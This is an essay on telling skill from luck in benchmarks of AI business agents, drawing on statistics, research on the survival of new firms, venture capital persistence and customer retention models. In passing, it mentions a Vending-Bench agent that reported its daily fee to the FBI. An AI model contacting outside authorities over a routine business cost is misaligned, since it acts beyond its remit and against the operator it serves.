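Taking the best run raises every agent's score, but it helps erratic agents most. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five averages 1.16. Suppose a steady agent averages $5 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, while an erratic one averages $4.5 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. The best of three averages $5.85 million for the steady agent and $7.04 million for the erratic one, so the agent with the lower average will usually rank higher. With five runs each, the erratic agent's best would average almost $1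 million more without any change in the agent.

Sol either made a fortune or failed, so its results look nothing like a bell curve. For such an agent, the best run mainly shows whether it succeeded at least once. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten still has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

The best run does show what an agent can do. This is useful when someone can make several attempts and keep the best one, as a programmer can by testing several versions of a program before installing one. But an owner can't run a company three times and keep the most profitable version.

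The mean is a fairer summary, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. Sol's mean has a standard error of $3.8 million, as large as the mean, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval from −$12.5 million to $20 million. A closing balance can't fall that far below zero, so the formula clearly doesn't work here. Bankruptcy counts are no more reliable. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, but an agent that goes bankrupt half the time would survive three runs one time in eight.

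All these runs also shared one seed. The three runs of each model differ because the model made different choices, which changed some of the market's responses. No run sampled a market with different competitors' moves or a different economic cycle. Suppose that differences between markets typically shift an agent's balance by $3 million, and that the model's own sampling shifts it by another $3 million. The average of three runs on one seed would then have a typical error of $3.5 million. One run on each of three seeds would reduce that to $2.4 million with the same amount of computing. Even a thousand runs on a single seed would leave an error of $3 million, because they would all share the same market.

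The same problem affects the rule-based baseline, which was the best of 24 versions on that seed. If all 24 had been equally good and differed only in how well they happened to suit that market, the best would still have scored, on average, 1.95 standard deviations above the average of all 24.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Sol's three runs had a mean of $3.8 million and a median of zero. An investor who backs a hundred such companies should look at the mean, because a few large successes can pay for many failures. Someone who puts all her savings into one company has more reason to look at the median, because she will probably lose everything. The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Qwen 3.7 Max never closed above $365,346, so it falls far behind Sol on the mean but beats it on the median. It also lost most of its opening $1 million in every run, so the owner of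 a single company would do better to use neither model.

Two agents can also have nearly the same average result but very different risks of bankruptcy. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged ¥259,000 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged ¥258,000. Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt, while Opus 4.6 did so in two of its five runs and made up for it in the others. An owner who can't afford a bankruptcy would much prefer Opus 4.7, but she couldn't learn this from the averages alone.

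The geometric mean is the right summary when gains compound. To calculate it for n results, we multiply them together and take the nth root. Suppose a business reinvests everything, and each quarter its capital either grows by 60 percent or shrinks by 40 percent, with equal probability. The average gain is 10 percent a quarter, so $1,000 grows to an average of $6,727 after five years. But a good quarter followed by a bad one multiplies the capital by 1.6 × 0.6, or 0.96, a loss of 4 percent over the two quarters. The geometric mean is therefore a loss of about 2 percent a quarter, and the median business ends with only $665. Fewer than half of these businesses finish above $1,000, and the average is high because a small number of them make very large gains.

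Andon Labs lets readers switch the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard between arithmetic and geometric means. A geometric mean across runs suits an owner who gives the agent the entire balance for each new run and whose profits grow in proportion to it. The arithmetic mean better suits a single vending machine, which holds limited stock and serves one street however much money its owner has. The geometric mean also falls to zero if a single run ends with nothing. That is correct for an owner who stakes everything each time, since she could never recover, but it makes an agent that goes bankrupt in one of fifty runs look the same as one that always fails. Where bankruptcies occur, reporting their frequency alongside the mean and the median is clearer.

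### Evidence from inside a run

A tester can sometimes learn more about an agent's skill from its individual decisions than from its closing balance, which reduces thousands of decisions to one number. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 times an agent reordered an item from an honest supplier. An agent that learns from experience should use the best price it has already obtained as its starting point. They measured how much more than that price the agents paid on later orders, then shuffled each agent's prices and measured again. Sixteen of the 18 models overpaid by more than they would have with the prices shuffled, 15 of them by over two standard deviations. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than their shuffled prices. With so many purchases, luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although it could explain a single model's result.

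Other measures taken within a run are almost as noisy as the final balance. The share of spending that goes to fraudulent suppliers depends on a handful of large orders, and for 15 of the 18 models its standard deviation over five runs was larger than its mean. Skill at one part of the job also doesn't guarantee a profit. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on assets, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th at avoiding fraud and earned the most.

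### Why the top performer may not be the most skilled

A record result can be no better as evidence of skill than a merely good one. *A normative theory of luck* describes three models in which this happens. In March's 1977 model, competition has already removed the weak candidates, so those who remain have similar skill and differ mostly in luck. In March's 1991 model, beating many rivals requires excessive risk, so the winner is likely to be a gambler who got lucky. In Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, the most successful can even be less skilled on average than those who did slightly worse, when success makes further success more likely.

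The first of these models applies directly to leaderboards. Suppose skill and luck each contribute a standard deviation of $1,000 to agents' scores. An agent that scores $2,000 above average will probably be about $1,000 above it in the next test, because half of the variation in scores comes from skill. If developers catch up until the standard deviation of skill is only $300, an agent with the same score will probably be just $165 above average next time. Most of the spread in scores then comes from luck, though the leaderboard may look almost as spread out as before.

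An invented example shows how Denrell and Liu's mechanism works. Half of all managers are strong and win a new contract with probability 0.6, while the other half are weak and win it with probability 0.4. Each competes for ten contracts. In half of the markets, each contract is a separate contest. In the other half, the winner of the first contract gets all the others through recommendations, and a manager who loses the first gets nothing. Managers who won exactly eight contracts must come from the markets with separate contests, and 92 percent of them are strong. Of those who won all ten, only 60 percent are strong, because nearly all of them come from markets where one lucky win brought the other nine. An employer who knew only the totals should therefore prefer a manager with eight wins to one with ten.

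The same calculation suggests accounting for how much early success makes later success more likely before judging the manager. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, propose a Bayesian method for doing this and apply it to simulated and real performance data. In an agent test, this means estimating how much of the final balance a lucky first month alone would have produced in the simulator. A tester can check this by starting several agents from the same point after such a month.

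Repeatedly removing the worst performers doesn't reliably separate skill from luck. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a simple model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This can happen when luck lasts from one round to the next and is occasionally enormous. The first rounds remove mostly weak candidates, but after many rounds the survivors may mainly be those who had a huge stroke of luck.

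### How long a company must excel

Business writers face this problem when they pick companies with outstanding records and look for the causes of their success. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* points out that books of this kind assume the companies earned their results through something they did. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) tested that assumption in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* by comparing the number of long-term high performers among US companies from 1965 to 2008 with the number that a random process would produce.

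Their random process is a Markov chain, in which a company's rank this year depends on its rank last year but on nothing earlier. This matters because good years tend to follow good years even when no company has a lasting advantage. Suppose there are 20,000 companies, and each one in the top tenth has a 60 percent chance of staying there for another year. Starting from any given year, we should expect 259 companies to spend five years in a row there. If ranks were redrawn every year, we should expect fewer than one. Under the Markov chain, a streak has to reach 16 years before the expected number of lucky companies falls below one.

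In an early version of the research, Henderson and his coauthors examined 865 companies with at least 11 years of data, adjusting for industry, size and general trends. According to *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about the work, they found 45 companies that had reached the top tenth in five or more years, while their simulations of pure chance produced about 37. On those figures, roughly four out of five of the apparent stars could have been lucky. The published paper is more positive, reporting more sustained high performers than chance would produce, judged by return on assets and by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. But chance still produced enough of them to fool many observers, so Henderson and colleagues recommend much stricter criteria. In the wider project, Deloitte counts fewer than 350 companies that stood out for their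 performance, or about 1.4 percent of the more than 25,000 studied over 45 years.

Picking the top model from a leaderboard involves a similar search. The Vending-Bench 2 table lists 63 models, and if all of them were equally good, the top score would still be expected to land about 2.3 standard errors above the average by chance. The top score is therefore likely to be partly luck, even if the model that earned it is also the best.

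### Trading against the market

Stock trading is the clearest case, because anyone can buy an index fund, and its return is an obvious baseline. It also shows how slowly evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent has a real average advantage of 3 percentage points a year over the index, and that advantage varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points. After T years, the standard error of its average advantage is 15/√T points, so the advantage reaches two standard errors only after 100 years. Even an exceptional advantage of 10 points takes nine years. Measuring results daily doesn't help, because a year of daily results adds up to the same total gain with the same total noise.

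Testers try to save time by replaying past markets. This brings back the problem of selection, since a researcher can try many strategies, shares and periods and report only the combination that worked. If we test 1,000 trading strategies that involve no skill, each at the 5 percent level, about 50 will look significantly different from the market, and about 25 of those will seem to beat it.

Earlier studies reported that investment strategies based on language models beat the market, but mostly over short periods and with few shares. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, and the advantages shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose, so they fell behind an index fund, and too aggressive when it fell, so they lost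 heavily.

Replaying the past also gives language models an unfair advantage, because they may have read about what happened next. Fan and colleagues guarded against a similar risk in their online shops by giving sales promotions fictional names, so that a model couldn't recognize China's largest shopping festival and set prices from memory. They also point to tests from 2025 and 2026 in which agents trade a live portfolio. A model can't remember prices that don't exist yet, but a live test covers only the time since it began. Developers usually replace a model long before it could trade for the nine years that even an exceptional trader would need to show skill rather than luck.

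### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester should start by deciding on the smallest difference worth detecting, and call it d. A few trial runs then give an estimate of s, the standard deviation of the difference between two agents' results. The number of runs each agent needs is about

n = 8 (s / d)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the 5 percent level. Detecting a difference half that size requires a test four times as long.

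Testing every agent on the same random seeds, and so in the same markets, can greatly reduce the standard deviation of the difference between agents. Suppose each agent's balance has a standard deviation of $4 million, and three-quarters of the variance comes from markets being good or bad for everyone. If the agents run in separate markets, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $5.7 million, and detecting a $2 million gap takes 64 runs each. If they run in the same markets and the tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's in each market, the shared luck cancels. The standard deviation then falls to $2.8 million, and 16 runs each are enough. Each agent should run once in each of 16 different markets, so that the result doesn't depend on which strategy happens to suit one market.

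Pairing works only if a seed produces the same market even when the agents act differently. When all random numbers come from one sequence, one extra draw caused by an agent shifts every later draw. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each part of the simulator its own sequence, so that market research, for example, reveals new groups of customers in the same order whatever the agent has done elsewhere.

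Bankrupt runs have to stay in the average, as they do in E-Commerce Bench. If Fan and colleagues had dropped GPT-5.5's two bankruptcies, its average would have risen from ¥702,000 to roughly ¥1.17 million, moving it from third place to second. Testers should publish every result, along with the mean, the median, the number of bankruptcies and a 95 percent interval for each difference between agents. When a few runs dominate the average, testers can calculate the interval by resampling. A computer draws a new set of markets from the original ones thousands of times, allowing repeats, averages the results each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of those averages. This method needs a few dozen markets to work well and is useless with three.

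By the formula, each agent would need to run 24 businesses on MMM-Bench to confirm a true gap of $113 between Astra and Claude, if the results stay as variable as they were. Andon Labs would learn more by spreading these businesses over several months and by giving all the agents some of the same business ideas, which would separate skill at choosing an idea from skill at carrying it out. Some gaps are too small to be worth confirming. Even if the ± figures on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard are standard deviations, confirming the $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would take about 770 separate year-long runs of each model, so it would be reasonable to list them as tied for second place.

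## What research on new firms says about early success

Economists have followed new firms for decades, so they can check how often early success lasts. Companies built on modern AI are too young for that check. One founded just after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is about four years old, so nobody can yet know what share of these companies survive five years. The older records are still useful because they show how much a firm's survival depends on things other than the skill of whoever runs it.

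### How long new firms last

About a third of new American businesses last ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the share for those that opened in 2013 in *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) quotes the bureau's survival rates of 79.6 percent after one year and 50.6 percent after five, which fit the same group. Axios (2025) reports a five-year rate of 51.6 percent for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. The bureau counts establishments, which are usually single locations (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*), so a restaurant chain that shuts one branch adds to the closures even if the chain is thriving.

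These rates are points on a survival curve, which shows the share of firms still trading at each age. The yearly risk of closing is the number of firms that close during a year divided by the number open at its start. This risk is 20.4 percent in the first year. It averages 10.7 percent a year over the next four years, as the share still trading falls from 79.6 to 50.6 percent, and 7.3 percent a year over the five years after that. After two decades, only about 4 percent of the remaining firms closed each year, based on counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018).

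The risk of closing would fall as a group of firms aged, even if no firm improved, if the weakest closed first. Suppose half of all new firms have a 30 percent risk of closing every year and the other half have a 5 percent risk. In the first year, 17.5 percent of firms close. By the sixth year, the risk is down to 9.5 percent because most of the weak firms are gone, though no firm has become safer. Average size can also rise while total employment falls. The survivors from 1994 averaged 9.1 employees in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017, but so many other firms had closed that the whole group employed 44 percent fewer people in 2017 than when it opened.

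Some firms are still trading when the data end, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call such records censored. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 firms that opened two years ago and 100 that opened one year ago. In each group, 20 firms close in their first year, and 12 of the older group's remaining 80 close in their second. That leaves 148 of the 200 firms open, or 74 percent, but this overstates two-year survival because half of the firms haven't had a second year. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each firm for as long as its record lasts. Of all 200 firms, 80 percent survive the first year, and of the 80 older firms that begin a second year, 85 percent survive it. Multiplying the two rates gives a two-year survival rate of 68 percent.

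The method assumes that firms whose records stop early are no more likely to close than others of the same age. This assumption can fail in tests of agents. An agent in trouble may use more messages per simulated day than one whose business is running well. In Vending-Bench, it would then reach the message limit on an earlier simulated day, perhaps just before it went bankrupt. A tester who treated it as an ordinary survivor would overestimate its chances of survival.

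Survival also depends on when a firm opens. According to the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025), 50.1 percent of the state's businesses that opened in 2008, at the start of a recession, were still open after three years, compared with 61.3 percent of those that opened in 2004 and 65.8 percent of those that opened in 2017. Differences in the owners' ability are unlikely to explain gaps this large. A fair judgment of a firm compares it with others that opened at the same time and in the same place. This is also why it matters that every business in MMM-Bench opened on Cyber Monday.

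### Closing without failing

Survival curves count a closure the same way whether the owner retired or went bankrupt. In 1996, the US Census Bureau surveyed people who had started businesses between 1989 and 1992. Among those whose businesses had since closed, about 29 percent said the business was successful when they decided to close it. Businesses started with no capital were among the most likely to close, but their owners called 41 percent of those closures successful. In retail, the figure was only 14 percent. About half of new firms with employees closed within four years, so the survey suggests that only about a third of all new firms with employees failed in their owners' view during that time.

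The answers need some caution, because owners may remember a closed business more favorably than its accounts justify. Owners of closed businesses were also harder to reach. Among firms with employees, 75 percent of those that replied to the survey were open after four years, compared with 45 percent of those that didn't. *Death is not a success*, an article on business closures, argues that researchers too often present failures as successes and that most closures are unsuccessful. The survey supports the claim about most closures, since about 70 percent of the owners described theirs as unsuccessful. But a tester who counts every closure as a failure would still misjudge a large minority.

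The distinction matters for an agent that shuts its business on purpose. Suppose that after a month an agent could pay its suppliers, refund open orders and close with $600 left. If it keeps trading, it expects to lose $100 a month, which would leave $100 after five more months and nothing after six. Carrying on would score higher on a test of survival five months from then, but the owner would much rather have the $600. Closing is the right decision when the owner can take out more money today than the business would be worth if it kept running.

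In a simulation, a tester can check a decision to close by copying the business on the day it closed and letting a caretaker run the copies. If the copies end with less than $600 on average, closing saved money, at least compared with letting the caretaker run the business. The test also has to let the agent stop its costs. In Vending-Bench, the agent that reported the daily fee to the FBI could not do this. A test that ended the fee on closure and reported deliberate closures separately from bankruptcies would let an agent show that it knows when to quit.

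### Reserves and coin flips

Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013), in *Growth paths and survival chances*, explain the survival of new firms with the gambler's ruin model. A gambler starts with a limited number of chips, plays a game of chance repeatedly, and has to leave when the chips run out. In a firm, the chips correspond to reserves, which are what it started with plus whatever it has gained since. Growth is close to random in this model, so a firm survives if its reserves can absorb its bad periods.

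Suppose a firm gains or loses one unit in each period, with even odds, and closes when it has nothing left. To find its chance of surviving 100 periods, we can imagine that it is allowed to borrow and keep playing, and call its final position S. Once a firm has reached zero, it is as likely to finish above zero as below it. For every firm that finishes below zero, then, we should expect another that also ran out of money but would have recovered. This gives

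P(closes within 100 periods) = P(S = 0) + 2 × P(S < 0)

A firm that starts with 5 units can't be at exactly zero after 100 periods, and it has a 30.9 percent chance of finishing below zero. It therefore has about a 62 percent chance of closing and a 38 percent chance of surviving. A firm that starts with 10 units has a 4.8 percent chance of finishing at zero and a 13.6 percent chance of finishing below it. Its chance of surviving is 68 percent, even though the two firms are equally good at business.

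This game seems like a test of skill if you look only at the survivors. The game is fair, so the average over all firms that start with 5 units stays at 5. Because the closed firms have nothing, the 38 percent that survive hold about 13 units on average, more than double what they started with.

A real advantage can produce the same survival rate as larger reserves. If the firm with 5 units wins 55 percent of the time instead of 50, it too has about a 68 percent chance of surviving 100 periods. A cautious firm that starts with 5 units and risks half a unit each period has the same chance of survival as one that starts with 10 and risks a whole unit. An agent that spends little may therefore stay in business longer than one that spends more, without being any better at choosing what to sell.

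Coad and colleagues compared the model with the bank records of 6,247 British firms that all began trading in the same quarter of 2004. In a 2011 draft covering 5,192 firms, they recorded whether each firm's sales growth was above or below the median each year. Over four years there are 16 possible sequences, and coin flips would put 6.25 percent of firms in each. Among the 2,184 firms that lasted five years, the actual shares ran from 5.2 to 7.6 percent, and 7.2 percent of firms beat the median all four times. They call these differences statistically significant, but they used a standard error about seven times too small. With the correct one, about half a percentage point, a spread like this would not be surprising from coin flips.

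Growth therefore looked close to random, but survival was related to past growth. Of the firms that had grown four times in a row, 5.6 percent closed the following year, compared with 26.4 percent of those that had declined four times. Firms that started larger also closed less often, and their risk of closing peaked later, about two years after opening. This fits the model, because a firm with more reserves can survive a longer run of early losses.

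Other results fit the simple game less well. In the game, a firm that wins twice and loses twice ends with the same reserves whatever the order. Among the British firms, 26.6 percent of those that had grown twice and then declined twice closed in the next year, compared with 9.0 percent of those that had declined twice and then grown twice. Sales at some of the declining firms may have fallen because their owners were already winding them down. Past growth also improved survival among firms of the same current size, whereas in the game only current reserves matter. But Coad and colleagues measured size by sales, and firms with equal sales can have different amounts in the bank.

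Coad and colleagues treat closure as failure, reasoning that few people start a business intending to close it within six years. They repeated the analysis without the large, growing firms most likely to have closed by choice, and the main results held. It is harder to rule out that skill affected growth. Owners' good and bad decisions could alternate as irregularly as coin flips, and the resulting bank records would look the same as those produced by luck. Splitting firms at the median also puts one that tripled its sales in the same class as one that barely beat the median. A longer record doesn't necessarily help. In *New venture survival and growth*, a follow-up on the 6,247 firms, Coad, Frankish and colleagues found that growth became harder to predict as the firms got older.

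In tests of agents, the opening balance affects the result. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt early in E-Commerce Bench, and a tester could find out how much the opening balance mattered by repeating its runs with twice the capital. If the early bankruptcies disappeared and the business then made money, the agent had a sound plan but too little cash to carry it out. If the agent only took longer to lose the larger sum, it would have a worse problem than a lack of cash. Planning carefully around a small budget is also a skill, so the second test should supplement the first.

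### Founders who succeed again

The best evidence that some founders are better than others comes from people who start more than one company. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders who joined American venture-backed companies up to 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After allowing for differences such as location, industry and the investors' experience, founders who had succeeded before had a 30 percent chance of succeeding again, compared with 22 percent for those who had failed before and 21 percent for first-time founders.

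Experience alone thus made little difference, while a previous success raised a founder's chance of success by more than a third. If each founder has a fixed chance of success, this gap implies that these chances average about 24 percent, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is a large difference between founders. But one success is still a weak sign of a good founder, since seven out of ten founders who had succeeded before did not succeed the next time.

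Part of a founder's success comes from choosing the right moment. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues separated timing from how well a founder did relative to others who started in the same industry and year, and found that both predicted later success. Founders at the 75th percentile for timing in their first company succeeded 30.5 percent of the time in their next one, compared with 23.7 percent for those at the 25th percentile. For performance relative to peers, the figures were 30.5 and 23.4 percent.

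Gompers and colleagues argue that good timing is a skill, because founders who had timed their first company well tended to time the next one well too. When the success rate predicted for the first company was ten percentage points higher, the success rate for the second company's industry and year was 1.7 points higher on average. But most repeat founders stayed in the same industry, and someone who started two internet companies during one long boom would seem to have timed both well. After adjusting for industry and year, the link shrinks to 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

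A previous success can also help a founder who is no more skilled than others. Engineers and customers are more willing to commit to a company they expect to last, and a founder's fame gives them a reason to expect that. Gompers and colleagues accept that this effect probably amplifies real differences in skill. They found less support for the idea that successful founders do better because they are rich, since those founders raised outside money earlier, not later. Their sample includes only founders backed by professional investors. Someone who fails and still gets backing for a second company is probably better than most who fail, so the data may understate how much founders differ.

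The magazine Entrepreneur describes British, Norwegian and American studies that found no advantage for repeat founders over beginners. These studies mostly tested whether having started a company before helps. In the venture capital data, it helped very little unless the earlier company had succeeded, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. A tester could look for the same pattern in agents by checking whether notes from a successful run improve the next run more than notes from a failed run do.

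### Investors who start well

Luck has a larger role in research on venture capital firms. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) studied whether the success of a firm's first ten investments predicts the success of its later ones. Their data covered 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Business School (2019). About one in five of the companies went public. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was 1.6 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 8 percent.

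Half of this effect disappeared when they compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company growth. The rest could still have come from a talent for picking or advising companies, so in the 2018 working paper Nanda and colleagues tried to remove that talent by replacing each firm's early record with the average record of other investors who had backed the same kinds of company at the same time. These averages predicted the firm's later success just as strongly. A firm's early success therefore depended largely on having been in the right market at the right time.

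Some investors might be good at finding such markets. To test this, Nanda and colleagues looked at what happened when investment firms entered industries and regions that were new to them. Firms with early successes chose these markets no better than the others did. After those successes, though, they invested more often alongside other firms, which brought them more offers, and they could wait until later funding rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the advantage that remained. On this account, a lucky start gives a firm a reputation, the reputation attracts better companies, and those companies' success seems to confirm that the firm was skilled all along. The effect fades slowly and is mostly gone by about the sixtieth investment.

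This explanation isn't settled. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf that found large and lasting differences between individual partners at the same firms but didn't establish their cause. The percentage of an investor's companies that go public is also an imperfect measure of its success. A firm that invests late will back more companies that go public, but it also pays more for its shares, so its profits may not rise as much as that percentage.

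The investor's profits can last for a decade and still add very little durable value for society. A company that accepts money from a famous firm could often have raised it from another. If the famous firm adds nothing except its name, it earns a return that another investor would have earned, just as the vending machine with the brighter sign took customers from the one across the corridor.

### Agents have many lives, but short ones

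These researchers had to compare different people in different circumstances, because no founder can restart the same company from opening day. A simulator can copy a business on any day, with its cash, stock, customers and reputation, and give the copies to different managers. Suppose agents A and B each run many copies of two businesses, one that had a lucky first month and one that had an unlucky one. From the lucky start, A finishes with $9,000 on average and B with $8,600. From the unlucky start, they average $5,400 and $5,000. A finishes $400 ahead of B from either start, but the lucky month adds $3,600 to both agents' results. If a test gave B the lucky start and A the unlucky one, B would finish $3,200 ahead on average.

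Separate runs also remove the advantage that early success gave the venture capital firms. If the simulator resets everything and the agent keeps no memory, a good first run can't bring better suppliers or more trusting customers in the second. A series of good results is then better evidence of skill than it would be for an investor. This doesn't apply within a long simulated run, or to a real shop that keeps its reviews and supplier accounts from month to month. A hundred runs by one model are also like a hundred companies started by one founder, so they can provide a lot of evidence about that model but may be a poor guide to its successor.

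The tests are very short compared with the lives of firms. Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that 13 percent of American establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 had closed within six months, and about 40 percent within two years. If the closures in the first six months were spread evenly, about one business in 400 would close within 77 hours, the length of MMM-Bench. At that rate, we should expect 0.04 closures among its 15 businesses, so survival can't separate good businesses from bad ones in so short a test. About a fifth of ordinary businesses would close within a year, but even a year-long test would need more than 900 businesses per agent to detect an improvement in survival from 80 to 85 percent.

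Staying in business also costs an agent less than it costs a person. The owner of a struggling café has to live on what it earns, and may close it because she has found a better job. An agent needs no salary, and in most tests the experimenter pays for its computing, so it can keep an unwanted website open for little more than the price of hosting. Astra's Exhibit Volume lost $18 in 77 hours in MMM-Bench. At that rate, its $1,000 would last about six months without a sale.

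## Telling repeat demand from a burst of attention

A shop run by an AI can look busy for weeks because people are curious about it. Some of them buy a coffee or a candle while they are there but have no reason to come back. Their spending counts the same in the closing balance as a regular customer's, so a tester who wants to know whether the business will last has to check which customers return.

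### What a sales total hides

Suppose two cafés each serve 300 customers a month. At the first, newspaper articles bring in 300 new people every month, and none comes back. The second loses a fifth of its customers each month and replaces them with 60 new ones. Their sales are identical as long as new customers keep arriving. If new customers stop coming, the first café has nobody to serve the next month, while the second still has 240 customers, and 192 the month after.

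A tester can see the difference much sooner by following cohorts. A cohort is a group of customers who first bought in the same period, and its retention is the share who stay from one period to the next. After one month, the first café's retention is zero and the second's is 80 percent.

Keeping the cohorts separate is important. Suppose a shop has 200 regulars, 90 percent of whom return each month, and a news story brings in 1,000 visitors. A third of the visitors return the next month, half of those return the month after, and 60 percent of those return the month after that. The shop's overall retention rises from 43 percent to 64 percent and then 75 percent. The regulars return at the same rate throughout, and the figure rises only because the visitors who were going to leave have left. A manager who cut prices after the first month would probably think the cut had worked. An agent that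 reads only the shop's totals could make the same mistake and keep the lower prices.

### Customers who differ in their chance of leaving

Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, explain rising retention with a simple model of subscribers. At the end of each period, every customer tosses a coin of her own and cancels if it lands heads. Her coin never changes, but some customers' coins land heads far more often than others'. The model describes the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. On average, a new customer's chance of leaving in the first period is a/(a + b). Among the customers who remain, the share who stay through period t is

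rₜ = (b + t − 1) / (a + b + t − 1)

Each period a customer stays is more evidence that her coin rarely lands heads, so the formula adds one to b.

With a = 1 and b = 2, retention is 67 percent in the first period, 75 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. A cohort of 300 customers shrinks to 200, then 150, then 120, so 40 percent remain. If a third had left in every period, 89 would remain, or 30 percent. The same sorting makes new firms seem to become safer with age.

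A manager who ignores the sorting can make two opposite mistakes. One is to undervalue loyal customers. If each customer brings in a margin of $10 a month, dividing that by the first month's churn of one-third gives a value of $30 for a new customer. Under the model, she is worth about $56 over the first two years alone, because some customers stay for a long time. A customer who has stayed three months has only a one-in-six chance of leaving in the fourth.

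The other mistake is to expect a launch crowd to behave like established customers. Suppose the manager sees that 80 percent of customers stayed last month and applies that rate to 300 newcomers. She expects 154 of them to remain after three months, but in an ordinary cohort only 120 would. If publicity brought them in, she may keep even fewer. With a = 2 and b = 1, which describes a crowd that mostly came out of curiosity, 300 customers fall to 100 after one month, 50 after two and 30 after three.

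Fader and Hardie tested the model on 12 years of data about ordinary and premium subscribers to an unnamed business. Of the ordinary customers, 63.1 percent stayed for the first year and 17.3 percent stayed for all 12. If churn had continued at the first year's rate, only 0.4 percent would have stayed that long. The model, fitted to the first seven years, overestimated how many customers would remain in year 12 by 2 percent for the ordinary group and 4 percent for the premium group. A curve with constant churn, fitted to the same years, underestimated them by 54 and 30 percent. A close fit to early sales is weak evidence that a forecast is right. For example, a quadratic curve matched the premium group's first seven years almost perfectly but overestimated year 12 by 92 percent, because it had begun to turn upward.

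Retention could also rise because individual customers become more attached to a product. Fader, Hardie and colleagues allow for this in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* with a model in which each customer's chance of leaving can change over time, though they still describe the original model as robust. The reason retention rises matters to an agent deciding whether to give launch customers a few free months. The offer might pay for itself if those customers would become attached in that time, but if retention rises only through sorting, most of them will leave when the free months end.

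Agent tests rarely last long enough to fit such a model well. In principle, two retention rates are enough, because the model has only two unknowns. For the ordinary group above, the first two years give a = 0.86 and b = 1.47. With those values, the model forecasts that 14.4 percent of customers will remain after 12 years, not far below the actual 17.3 percent. But in the premium group, retention fell from 86.9 percent in the first year to 85.5 percent in the second. No values of a and b can produce a fall, so two years of data give no usable forecast for that group. A tester needs data from several periods, each long enough for customers to decide whether to come back.

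### When nobody cancels

A subscriber who leaves has to cancel, but a café customer simply stops coming. A tester has to infer from her past visits whether she has left or is only between purchases. In one of the standard models that Jerath, Fader and Hardie discuss, a customer can leave only immediately after a purchase. Suppose she buys at random times at an average rate of λ per week, and has a probability p of leaving after each purchase. If she has now been away for s weeks, the probability that she is still a customer is

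(1 − p)e^(−λs) / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λs)]

The numerator is the chance that she stayed after her last purchase but has not bought since. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that she left. If p is 10 percent, someone who came twice a week and has been away for two weeks has only a 14 percent chance of still being a customer. Someone who came once every four weeks and has also been away for two weeks has an 85 percent chance.

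The full models estimate these rates for each customer from everyone's purchases. This requires a record of who bought what and when, which a shop can get from loyalty cards or from anonymous codes for payment cards. A shop that records only its daily takings can't do the calculation.

### Hits, crowds and misleading customers

Popularity also attracts more customers by itself, so one success in one market can be weak evidence of the product's quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some visitors chose without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest entered one of eight separate copies of the market, where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded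 each song. All eight copies began with the same songs and no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different copies of the website. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, finished first in one copy and 40th in another, though it ranked 26th among people who chose independently. The most popular songs took a larger share of downloads when visitors could see the download counts, and results became less predictable when the website sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs of middling quality could finish almost anywhere.

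Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false popularity by swapping the download counts partway through a similar experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. A burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects for a seller without much benefit to customers, who might have been happier with something else.

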